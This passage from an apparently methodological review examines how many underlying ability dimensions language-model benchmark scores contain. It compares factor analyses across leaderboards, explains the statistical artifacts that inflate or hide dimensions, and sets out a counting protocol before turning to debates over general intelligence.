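The scores differ less than these counts do. When J tasks have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must account for at least (1 + (J − 1)r)/J of the variance. The average correlation was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data and, according to Zhu, 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, so the first component accounts for at least 58 percent of the variance in the former and at least 75 percent in the latter. It accounts for 75 percent in the Danish data, 79 percent in Zhu's, nearly 80 percent in Ruan's and about half in Epoch AI's. All of these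 tables contain one large dimension, and the counts differ mainly because the researchers kept different numbers of smaller ones.

### The first counts

Burnell and colleagues analyzed results from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. They found three factors using the Hull method, which picks the number beyond which adding factors improves the fit only a little. They interpret the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, which is how well a model predicts ordinary text. Together they account for 82 percent of the variance. The fit was poor, with an RMSEA of 0.26, and they attribute this to the small number of models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same groups of tasks.

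The language-modeling factor depended on the choice of both tests and models. Four of the 27 tests measured language modeling directly, and developers had trained eight of the 29 models to follow instructions. That training correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor but at −0.50 with the language-modeling factor, so mixing the two kinds of model helped separate the factors. Most of the later studies include no direct tests of language modeling and could not have found this factor.

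Ilić and Gignac instead specified possible structures in advance and checked how well each fitted the data. They found a general factor and a narrower factor for tests of knowledge, reading and writing.

Ruan and colleagues used only base models, which have had no training in following instructions. They describe their three components as general ability, reasoning and programming. The three account for about 97 percent of the variance, but no test identified three as the right number. A threshold of 75 percent of the variance would have given one component, and 85 percent would have given two.

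The Danish tasks included answering citizenship exam questions, summarizing news and judging the mood of tweets. Both parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule gave one factor. Holm and colleagues report that this factor explains about 95 percent of the variance, compared with 75 percent for the first principal component. The higher figure probably leaves out variance specific to single tasks.

### Eight factors from 44 tasks

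The number of tasks in a study limits how many factors it can find. Eight tasks have 28 correlations between them, and five factors would need 30 independent loadings to explain them, so the limit is four factors. By the same reasoning, the limit is six factors for ten tasks and seven for twelve. Five of the studies in the table therefore had too few tasks to find eight factors, whatever their models could do.

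Maimon and colleagues used 44 tasks, which allowed for many more factors. The tasks range from grammar and sentiment to summarizing news, answering medical questions and solving mathematics problems. The factors often do not follow task formats. MNLI and QNLI both test whether one text follows from another, but they load on different factors. Mathematics problems share a factor with summarizing stories, perhaps because both require exact answers.

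The count of eight factors depends heavily on lenient rules. The Kaiser rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, a limit that is far too low for a table of this shape. Parallel analysis would require the eighth component to have an eigenvalue of about 1.9 or more. Two of the eight factors also look weak. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment, or above 0.33 on the one for truthful instruction-following. Neither factor accounts for more than about 14 percent of any task's variance.

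Some evidence favors eight factors over nearby numbers. When Maimon and colleagues refitted the model with six or seven factors, some of the original eight merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight changed much less and the added factors were largely redundant. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

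### One factor on newer models

The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed all have loadings above 0.76 on a single factor, which accounts for 75 percent of the total variance. Zhu also found a single factor, using July 2026 scores for a more recent set of models. The two results are not independent, because both studies took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

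Zhu also checked whether the smaller dimensions contain anything useful, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven with either one factor or three. For the four benchmarks that involve paid professional work or multi-step use of tools, three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. Any number of factors from two to five did better than one. The advantage is small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Still, the result suggests that parallel analysis can discard dimensions that help with prediction.

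A different kind of test might add another dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing picture in a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. This is only a hint, because the comparison covered at most ten models, but the ten benchmarks in their factor analysis could not have revealed such a dimension.

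Epoch AI used a wider range of tests and found the clearest candidate for a second dimension. The first component in its analysis has similar positive weights for benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and games. The second component is borderline, because it is about as large as parallel analysis gives for random data. Its weights are positive for agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, where a model takes many steps on its own. They are negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

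The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The method may have exaggerated the contrast. Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from the five most similar models. Models from the same developer tend to be similar, so the estimates could make them look even more alike.

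### Agent tasks and the range across benchmarks

Studies of agent tasks give no consistent number. Zhu's four benchmarks of professional work and tool use did not form a separate factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compares 12 models on 50 strategy games and finds one factor. A second factor explained 16 percent of the variance, less than the 18 percent expected if only one factor existed. However, 12 models are too few to rule out a modest second factor.

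Analyses of single tasks give higher numbers. Sha and Zhao computed the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks, including several for agents. The table shows part of the range:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scores per model | Models or agents | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (instruction version) | Practical programming | 1,140 | 126 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 500 | 134 | 7.9 |
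| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 494 | 195 | 5.9 |
| AgentBench | General agent tasks | 5 | 25 | 2.2 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Calling software tools | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 |
| GAIA | General agent tasks | 3 | 3,098 | 1.2 |

These figures depend partly on how the tests are scored, so they are not counts of abilities. Effective dimensionality can't exceed the number of scores per model, so GAIA's figure could not have been above 3. Noise in single right-or-wrong answers inflates the result, which helps explain why MMLU-Pro's figure is 6.8 by question but only 1.1 by subject. Sha and Zhao estimate that correcting for right-or-wrong scoring would roughly halve the figures, to about 17 for BigCodeBench and 4 for SWE-bench Verified.

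The ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable than the numbers. When Sha and Zhao cut the tables to 300 tasks and 50 models, the number for BigCodeBench's other version fell from 28.9 to 19.7. The number for SWE-bench Verified fell only from 7.9 to 7.5, and the function-calling benchmark stayed at 1.5.

They also shuffled the columns of these three benchmarks, as in parallel analysis. Eight components of BigCodeBench were larger than their shuffled counterparts, compared with roughly four to six for SWE-bench Verified and one for function calling. BigCodeBench's eighth component passed narrowly, at 1.03 times the shuffled value. The same rule therefore gave counts from one to eight across the three benchmarks, although they differed in models as well as tasks.

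### The same scores under different rules

Holm and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of criteria, because they applied two rules to each of five score matrices:

| Benchmark collection | Models | Tasks | Kaiser rule | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their Danish tests | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
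| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The rules give factor counts that never differ by more than one here. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, parallel analysis kept a second factor that explains only 3 percent of the variance. Holm and colleagues probably used the common-factor version of parallel analysis, which can keep such small factors when there are thousands of models.

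Other analyses of the same leaderboard give higher numbers. Kearns kept five factors after a parallel analysis. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) adopted seven, a general factor and one for each of the six benchmarks.

Huang and Gu used questions from an earlier version of the leaderboard. Their statistical model gives each question an easiness and three loadings, and gives each language model three factor scores. It multiplies each score by the matching loading, adds the products to the easiness to get a total M, and converts M into the probability of a correct answer, 1/(1 + e^(−M)). Modeling probabilities avoids some of the false dimensions that right-or-wrong answers create in ordinary correlations.

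They chose three factors because the results stayed stable and easy to interpret when they split the data at random. One factor mainly involves school mathematics problems from GSM8K, another common-sense questions from HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the third TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. That stability is a good reason to take the three factors seriously, but it doesn't rule out a fourth. Each factor also corresponds to only one or two benchmarks, so it may partly reflect how those benchmarks word and score their questions.

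*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses three factors, a choice that is also partly a matter of judgment. One factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis allows up to three. In some of the paper's prediction tests, two factors or more than three did better than three.

For the eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the component version of parallel analysis keeps two factors and the common-factor version keeps three. The RMSEA does not reach the level of a close fit with any number of factors. The paper therefore firmly concludes only that there are at least two factors, and uses three for description.

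### Different models, different dimensions

The count can also change with the group of models, even when the benchmarks stay the same. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by overall score and analyzed them in groups of 500. The effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the strongest models vary more because their developers have different training priorities. Noise may also contribute, since real differences are small within a group of models with similar overall scores.

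The age of the models also affects how much of the variance the first component explains. On five benchmarks, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 92 percent for models from one period and 77 percent for models from the next. Parallel analysis still gives one factor in both periods.

Some dimensions mostly distinguish groups of models, as Epoch AI's second component does. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component separates pre-2025 agents from later ones, putting a random pair with one agent from each group in the right order 97 percent of the time. The third component separates agents built on freely downloadable models from those built on proprietary ones. A researcher who tested only proprietary agents from a single year would probably find fewer dimensions in the same 500 tasks.

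## Why do the counts disagree, and which survive checking?

The counts disagree partly because the rules do. Sha and Zhao applied three rules to the same tables of right and wrong answers:

| Benchmark | Effective dimensionality | Parallel analysis | Kaiser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
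| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

All three put BigCodeBench first, but they agree on little else. A larger problem is that no rule corrects the score matrix for near-copies of models, model size, the choice of models, right-or-wrong scoring or differences in task difficulty, each of which can add a dimension or hide one. The counts that best survive checking are small, usually one large dimension and one or two smaller ones. Most of the higher counts have never been strictly checked.

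### Near-copies

Parallel analysis treats every row of the score matrix as an independent model, but many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues sorted 4,281 of the leaderboard's models into 54 families.

Near-copies make chance correlations larger than they would be with the same number of independent models. Suppose the 54 families were equally large, and the scores of two models in the same family correlated at 0.5. The correlations between tasks would then be about as precise as if they came from 200 independent models. For 19 unrelated tasks, the largest eigenvalue due to chance is about 1.1 with 4,281 independent models and about 1.7 with 200. A component with an eigenvalue of 1.5 would therefore easily pass a parallel analysis that assumed 4,281 independent models, but it could still be due to chance.

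This affects the five factors that Kearns kept for the 19 BBH tasks, because the test assumed that the 4,395 models were independent. The first factor is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for the smaller ones is weaker than the test result suggests.

There is no standard rule for how much less weight to give near-copies of a model. The correlation of 0.90 between retrained versions of Qwen2.5 was calculated across all the questions they answered, pooled together. But *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* points out that the leaderboard ranks models by an equally weighted average of benchmarks, so the similarity that matters for the ranking can be different.

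Model families can also create dimensions. In BigCodeBench, the second component separates models specialized in code from general-purpose ones, and the sixth separates the Llama-3-70B family from GPT-4-class models. These may be real differences in ability, but they would not appear in a table without those families.

A researcher can check for this problem by repeating the count with one model per family, or with whole families left out. Grouping by family may not be enough, though. Hardy and colleagues found that the account that uploaded a model explains about 9 percent of the variance in leaderboard scores, while the model's architecture explains 4 percent. They think the account reflects unrecorded choices about training data and tuning.

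### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size alone can make scores rise together. Kearns measured this by fitting an S-shaped curve to each BBH task that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters. Size explained 52 percent of the variance on the task it predicted best and 12 percent on the task it predicted worst. Kearns then subtracted the curves and analyzed what was left:

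| | Original scores | After subtracting the effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| First eigenvalue, out of 19 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Factors kept by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

The main dimension shrank by a fifth but still accounted for about half of the variance. Some of that half may still reflect scale, since models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text. The count rose, as expected when a large factor that hides smaller ones weakens, although the sixth factor only just passed.

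Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one of the five factors accounts for 72 percent of the variance the tasks share. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and straightens the S-shaped curves, the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

However, straightening the curves without including size gives 41, 37 and 14 percent, so including size hardly changes the split. The factors in the preferred model can also correlate, so a general ability could remain in those correlations without being a separate factor. Size explains only 47 percent of the variance in the original dominant factor.

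A prediction test also suggests that the scores reflect much more than model size. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18 tasks, and predicted the top fifth of the scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with five principal components and 1.16 with the preferred statistical model. Size alone did worst on all 19 tasks. The difference between the other two methods was not statistically significant, and one task about the timing of events accounted for about 70 percent of it.

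Hardy and colleagues link about 40 percent of the variance in leaderboard scores to model size. Most of this comes from differences in how much size helps, for example across benchmarks, rather than from a uniform benefit. In their analysis, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor and 0.52 on a separate factor for MMLU-Pro. The corresponding changes on the separate factors for the other five benchmarks are between −0.08 and 0.13.

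Removing the effect of model size from the scores is not always the right choice, because it changes the question from how the available models differ to how models of equal size differ. The number of dimensions can be different for each question.

### The choice of models

The correlation between MATH and MuSR, as we saw, is positive on the full leaderboard but negative in a subset of 188 models. Sha and Zhao attribute most of this reversal to model size, but their own figures don't support that:

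| Models | Correlation between MATH and MuSR | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | about +0.5 | +0.32 |
| Subset of 188 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

Holding size constant narrows the gap between the two groups only from about 1.1 to 0.95. The +0.32 figure covers the 3,502 models whose size is known. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that selection or training styles may also affect results in the subset, which contains the models with public scores for each subtask. The subset over-represents well-known models and includes at least 161 models with 14 billion parameters or more.

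Selecting strong models can by itself reverse a correlation. If two normally distributed scores correlate at +0.5 across 4,576 models, they would correlate at about −0.44 among the 188 models with the highest combined score. A model with a modest score on one test is included only if its score on the other is very high, so within the selected group, higher scores on one test tend to accompany lower scores on the other. Sha and Zhao didn't select models by score, but well-known models are often strong, so their selection may have had a similar effect.

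Effective dimensionality can't detect a change in a correlation's sign, because it depends on squared correlations and treats −0.5 the same as +0.5. A better check is to compare the correlations themselves across several groups of models. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stays between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups that Sha and Zhao tried. But although all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively on the full leaderboard, six correlate negatively in the subset of 188.

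The number of models matters too. Sha and Zhao describe how effective dimensionality grows with the number of models, n, by the formula

D(n) = D∞ × n / (n + h)

where D∞ is the value for an unlimited number of models and h is the number of models needed to reach half of it. For SWE-bench Verified, D∞ is 8.4 and h is 7, so the 134 agents tested are plenty. For BigCodeBench, D∞ is 35.4 and h is 35, so the figure is still rising at 153 models. With only 10 models it is 7.

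MMLU-Pro has an effective dimensionality of 6.8 in one set of 47 models and 20.8 in another set of 118. The second figure is about three times the first, which is more than the 2.5-fold increase that the formula allows at most for these set sizes, although Sha and Zhao consider the two figures consistent with the formula. The two sets probably also differ in the kinds of models they contain.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

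Scoring an answer only as right or wrong discards information about how close the model came, which weakens the correlations between questions. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one ability, and a finer measure of performance would correlate at 0.5 between any two of them. If half of the models pass each question, the right-or-wrong scores correlate at only 0.33. This raises the effective dimensionality from 3.9 to 8.3, although there is only one ability.

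*Tetrachoric* correlations correct for this by estimating how strongly the finer measures would correlate if they followed a bell curve. This correction roughly halves Sha and Zhao's figures. The result still isn't a count of abilities, as the 3.9 in the example shows, because variance specific to single questions remains.

To measure the total error, Sha and Zhao simulated tables of 500 tasks and 100 models with a known number of abilities, between 1 and 20. Effective dimensionality was 1.5 to 8 times too high, and the error was largest when there were few abilities. It still ranked the tables almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.98 between its values and the true numbers. Parallel analysis was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.99.

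Converting percentage scores into passes and failures can also raise the count. The leaderboard's six benchmarks have an effective dimensionality of 1.7 with the original scores, 2.7 if a score above 30 percent counts as a pass, and 3.0 if the cutoff is 40 percent.

The count also depends on which averages researchers subtract before the analysis. For BigCodeBench, subtracting each task's average gives a count of 29, subtracting each model's average gives 4.4, and subtracting both gives 62. The 4.4 is low because subtracting only each model's average leaves differences in task difficulty in the table, and these form one large dimension.

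### One ability seen through easy and hard tasks

A second component can appear even when one ability determines every score exactly. Suppose a model with ability a answers this percentage of questions correctly on a task of difficulty d:

100 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 and passes 50 when ability equals difficulty. The table gives the scores of five models on tasks with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2:

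| Ability | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| −2 | 50 | 12 | 2 | 48 |
| 0 | 88 | 50 | 12 | 76 |
| 2 | 98 | 88 | 50 | 48 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 12 |

The medium task correlates at 0.92 with each of the others, but the easy and hard tasks correlate at only 0.74 with each other. Differences in ability mainly change the easy score among weak models and the hard score among strong models. The eigenvalues are 2.72, 0.26 and 0.02, and the second component is the easy score minus the hard score.

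The second component is too small to count with three tasks, but with ten tasks at each level of difficulty, the eigenvalues are ten times as large, so the second is 2.6. The Kaiser rule would then keep two components, and so would parallel analysis with 100 models spread evenly over the five levels of ability.

Plotting the second component against the first can reveal the false dimension. The points form an arch because the difference between easy and hard scores is small for the weakest and strongest models and large for those in between. Two separate abilities would normally give a more scattered cloud. Another check is to fit a statistical model in which scores rise with a single ability along S-shaped curves, and see whether it explains the scores without a second dimension.

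Kearns's three main factors look like groups of easy, medium and hard tasks. Scores on the first, which involves counting objects and reading simple tables, rise among fairly small models. Scores on the second, which involves logical deduction and sarcasm, rise at larger model sizes. The third, which involves keeping track of objects as they change places, appears mostly in the largest models. One ability tested at three levels of difficulty could produce the same sequence, though Kearns interprets the factors as different abilities.

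Some evidence counts against this simpler explanation. Straightening the curves improved the fit, lowering the RMSEA from 0.088 to 0.062, but it left three sizable factors. If one ability and S-shaped curves explained everything, a single factor should have been enough. However, Kearns had already fixed the number of factors at five, and straightening the curves magnifies the noise in scores just above the guessing level, so these results don't settle whether BBH measures three abilities or one.

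### From 29 dimensions to two

The count for BigCodeBench, for example, shrinks with each check. Its effective dimensionality is 29, but only eight components are larger than their counterparts in shuffled data. Sha and Zhao then split the 153 models into random halves 50 times and checked whether the same components appeared in both halves. The first component did so reliably, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second marginally, at 0.69. Correlations for the rest were below 0.5.

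This last check may be too strict for the smaller components. The third accounts for 2.2 percent of the variance and the fourth for 1.5 percent. When components are this similar in size, a small change in the data can mix them together, even if the directions they cover as a group stay the same. Matching components one at a time would then miss that the group is stable. Each half also contains only about 76 models.

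The check is too lenient in another respect, because related models can fall into different halves. The evidence for BigCodeBench therefore supports at least one dimension, probably two, and at most about eight.

### Six structures for the same leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues tested whether factor structures could predict answers in addition to fitting correlations. They drew 400 random samples of questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks, fitted six structures to each sample, and used them to predict answers left out of the fitting. The prediction score is the probability that a structure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

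| Structure | RMSEA | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Six benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

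The structure with a general factor and six unrelated benchmark factors does well on both measures, and Hardy and colleagues prefer it. They attribute the poor predictions of the two structures with freely correlated factors to overfitting, but the drop is surprisingly large for that. Letting six unrelated factors correlate adds only 15 correlations to estimate, which should do little harm when there are thousands of models. A numerical problem in estimating the factor scores could also explain the drop.

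The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which six unrelated factors fit worst. The predictions don't show that a general factor exists, because the six unrelated factors predict equally well without it. A model's results on other MATH questions are probably enough to predict its answer to a new one. Hardy and colleagues also warn that, in studies of people, the structure they prefer tends to make the general factor look stronger than it is. Nobody knows whether it does the same for language models.

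They also assigned questions to the six benchmarks at random. With these random labels, the RMSEA of their preferred structure worsened from 0.049 to 0.058, about the same as for a general factor alone. By this measure, the real labels contain information that random ones don't. But by another common measure, the comparative fit index, the random labels still gave nearly half of the real labels' improvement over a single factor. Extra factors can therefore improve the fit even when they correspond to nothing real.

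Some of the seven factors are also hard to measure. Reliability, where 1 means no measurement error, was typically 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for IFEval's factor and 0.62 for MATH's. It was between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks' factors, partly because each sample contained few questions.

Instruction-following is the strongest candidate for a second dimension. Leaderboard models that use a chat template, a standard format for conversations, scored 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor and 0.22 lower on the general factor, with other recorded differences held constant. This is only an association, but it suggests that developers can change instruction-following without changing everything else. Mathematics is a plausible third dimension. For this leaderboard, a count of two or three is therefore more defensible than seven.

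### Changes among stronger models

A count can also go out of date as models improve. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, effective dimensionality falls from the weakest models to the upper-middle ones, then rises again among the strongest. A ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the fall, because the downward trend became stronger when Sha and Zhao rescaled every benchmark to equal variance within each group of models.

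The rise at the top also looks too large to be due to chance. In repeated samples of 300 models, the average was 2.7 for the strongest group and 1.6 for the upper middle, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of 0.8 to 1.35. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats nearly identical models as independent.

Models that are nearly identical may also explain part of the dip. On SWE-bench Verified, adding one random early agent to the later ones raised the effective dimensionality in 86 percent of trials, so that measure is sensitive to how similar the models are.

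Noise may matter too. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* examined 394 claims that one model on this leaderboard is better than the next. Only three passed an ordinary test of statistical significance.

On SWE-bench Verified, a ceiling effect does seem to matter. Effective dimensionality fell by 28 percent as the agents' average success rate rose from 25 to 66 percent, but the trend disappeared in the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than a fifth. Once nearly all agents solve a task, it no longer helps to distinguish them, so effective dimensionality can fall even if the agents' abilities are as varied as before.

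The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025, so its strongest models are well behind today's. The rise at the top is a reason to repeat the count on current models, but we can't predict the new count from it.

### A protocol for counting

A researcher can guard against most of these problems in five steps:

1. **Plant a known answer.** Simulate score matrices with one, two, three and five abilities, and run the whole analysis on each. The simulated data should have the same number of models and tasks as the real data, the same range of difficulty, the same scoring and the same family structure. If the method finds three dimensions when there is only one ability, finding three in the real data means little.
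2. **Use several criteria.** Include at least one that tends to miss closely related abilities, such as the component version of parallel analysis, and one that can detect them, such as a comparison of factor models. If they disagree, report both results.
3. **Resample by family.** Leave out whole families of models, and repeat the analysis with one model per family. Check whether the smaller dimensions survive as a group as well as one by one. Repeat the count with size held constant, and separately for weaker and stronger models.
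4. **Predict hidden results.** Hide an entire benchmark and predict its scores for families that played no part in the fitting. Hiding single questions is too easy, because other questions from the same benchmark reveal most of the answer. Keep an extra dimension only if it improves these predictions by more than chance would.
5. **Report a range.** The lower end is the number of dimensions that pass every check, and the upper end is the number that exceed chance in at least one suitable test. State which models and tasks the range covers, when the models were released, and how the researchers scored the answers and subtracted averages.

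## Does one dominant dimension mean one underlying ability?

Nearly every score matrix for language models has one dominant dimension. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and attributed it to a single cause, general intelligence, usually written *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that his account combines the statistical fact that one component summarizes the scores well with the theory that one thing inside the test-takers makes the scores correlate.

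It is well established that one dimension dominates language models' test scores, but several mechanisms other than a single underlying ability would produce the same correlations. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others can help distinguish these explanations. So far, the results count against both a single ability that governs everything and a set of entirely unrelated abilities.

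### A thousand abilities that look like one

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 independent abilities, each with a variance of 1 across models, and a model's score on a test is the sum of its levels on a random 500 of them. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores on each test have a variance of 500.

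Two tests have about 250 abilities in common, because half of the abilities behind the first test also fall in the second test's random half. Only these common abilities make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their means) is about 250. The correlation is therefore

250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

Chance changes this result very little. Two tests will usually share between 234 and 266 abilities, which gives correlations between 0.47 and 0.53.

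The correlation matrix of ten such tests has 1 on the diagonal and about 0.5 everywhere else. Its first eigenvalue is the total of any row, 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the first component accounts for 55 percent of the variance. The other nine eigenvalues are about 0.5 each. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces all the correlations, and parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule would both give one factor. Yet only about one of the 1,000 abilities contributes to all ten tests, since 1,000 / 2¹⁰ is roughly 1.

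Tests can also differ in how many abilities they use. If one test uses a share p of the abilities and another uses a share q, the same steps give a correlation of √(pq). A one-factor model with loadings of √p and √q gives the same correlation, so correlations alone can't distinguish the two models.

Tredoux (2025), a commentary on the dispute between Thomson and Spearman, argues that this match favors Spearman. Any of Thomson's abilities can help with any test, so Tredoux sees them as general ability cut into pieces. This argument is stronger for language models than for people, because the models' scores correlate more strongly. For benchmarks to reach the average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data, each would have to use 73 percent of the abilities, and about 23 of the 1,000 would contribute to all twelve benchmarks. The difference between the two accounts still matters to developers,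 because in Thomson's model they could improve one ability and leave the rest unchanged.

### What positive correlations guarantee

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, argues that factor analysis will find a general factor in any data with only positive correlations, whatever produced them. The variance of a weighted sum of rescaled scores is found by multiplying each pair of tests' weights by their correlation and adding up the results. If every correlation is positive and the other weights are positive, changing a negative weight to a positive one of the same size can't lower this total. The weighted sum with the most variance therefore has only positive weights, as a general factor does.

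The algebra doesn't guarantee that the factor will be large, but it often is. Shalizi generated 1,000 random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and one factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average. Shalizi then simulated a version of Thomson's model in which 1,000 people took eleven tests that depended on 2,766 independent abilities. One factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance in that run, compared with an average of 29 percent over 1,000 repetitions. A standard test on the same run found no evidence of a second factor, although only three abilities contributed to all eleven tests.

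In several studies of language models, the first component accounts for 75 to 80 percent of the variance in scores, so the scores correlate more strongly than we would expect from an arbitrary set of positive correlations. A single ability could explain this, but a sampling model could explain it equally well if the tests overlap enough in the abilities they draw on.

Shalizi doesn't claim to have disproved general intelligence, and compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests plotting each test-taker's scores as a point instead of looking at the correlations between tests. If one factor and measurement error produced all the scores, more precise tests would bring the points closer to a line. The points would stay scattered under Thomson's model, but they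 would also do so if there were a general ability plus a separate skill for each test, as most defenders of *g* believe. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014), the philosopher Kent Johnson treats the factor model as an example of a wider problem in science, in which the evidence fits more than one theory.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*. Abilities start out independent, but progress in one makes it easier to develop the others, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from a textbook. In a simplified version, each of ten abilities settles at the level

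x = k + 0.075 × (sum of the other nine abilities)

where k is the ability's own potential and the ten potentials are independent. Solving the ten equations together gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two abilities. A factor analysis would again find one general factor, although nothing in the model is general.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's. Each test uses many mental processes, but some, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, are used in far more tests than others. These processes also act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of an algebra problem halfway through will fail it however good their algebra is. For a language model doing long tasks, a comparable bottleneck might be keeping to the original goal or checking whether a step worked.

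### Developers who improve everything at once

Scores could also correlate because developers improve many unrelated abilities at the same time. Newer models would then be better at all of them without any ability affecting another. If release date accounted for half of the variance on every benchmark and the remaining variance were independent across benchmarks, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.5.

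Release date has some effect on how strongly benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI observes that correlations are higher between benchmarks that cover long periods, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In its analysis, the median correlation was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both for pairs of benchmarks within a category, such as mathematics, and for pairs from different categories.

If release date alone explained the correlations, they would disappear among models released at about the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares such groups on four benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. These groups are tiny, but the first figure suggests that something besides release date connects the scores. That need not be a single ability,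 since models from the same year still differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them.

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve broadly only because customers want many abilities and developers work on each one. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, looked like a product of the contingent world. Early language models looked more like products of the deep world, because training on ordinary web text let them outperform specialized systems on many language tasks.

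Epoch AI takes its second component, "Claudiness", as evidence for the contingent world, though it acknowledges that the evidence is weak because the component is borderline. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software, and without a separate effort on advanced mathematics, its models did not turn out to be exceptional at it. If the component is real, developers can raise some scores more than others, so the deep world can't be literally true.

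Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though they might spend the money even if that training also helped elsewhere. It suggests checking whether an unusual new benchmark follows the general dimension. But only a model's developers know what its training data contained, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for it.

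### Differences between models and structure inside one

All the evidence so far comes from comparing models with one another. Psychologists have long debated whether such comparisons reveal anything about a single mind. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people describes how they differ, and need not correspond to any process within one person. In 2004 Peter Molenaar explained that the structure of differences between people matches the structure of variation within one person only if everyone follows the same process and its statistical properties stay constant over time. Training is meant to change a model's properties, so there is little reason to expect the two structures to match in language models.

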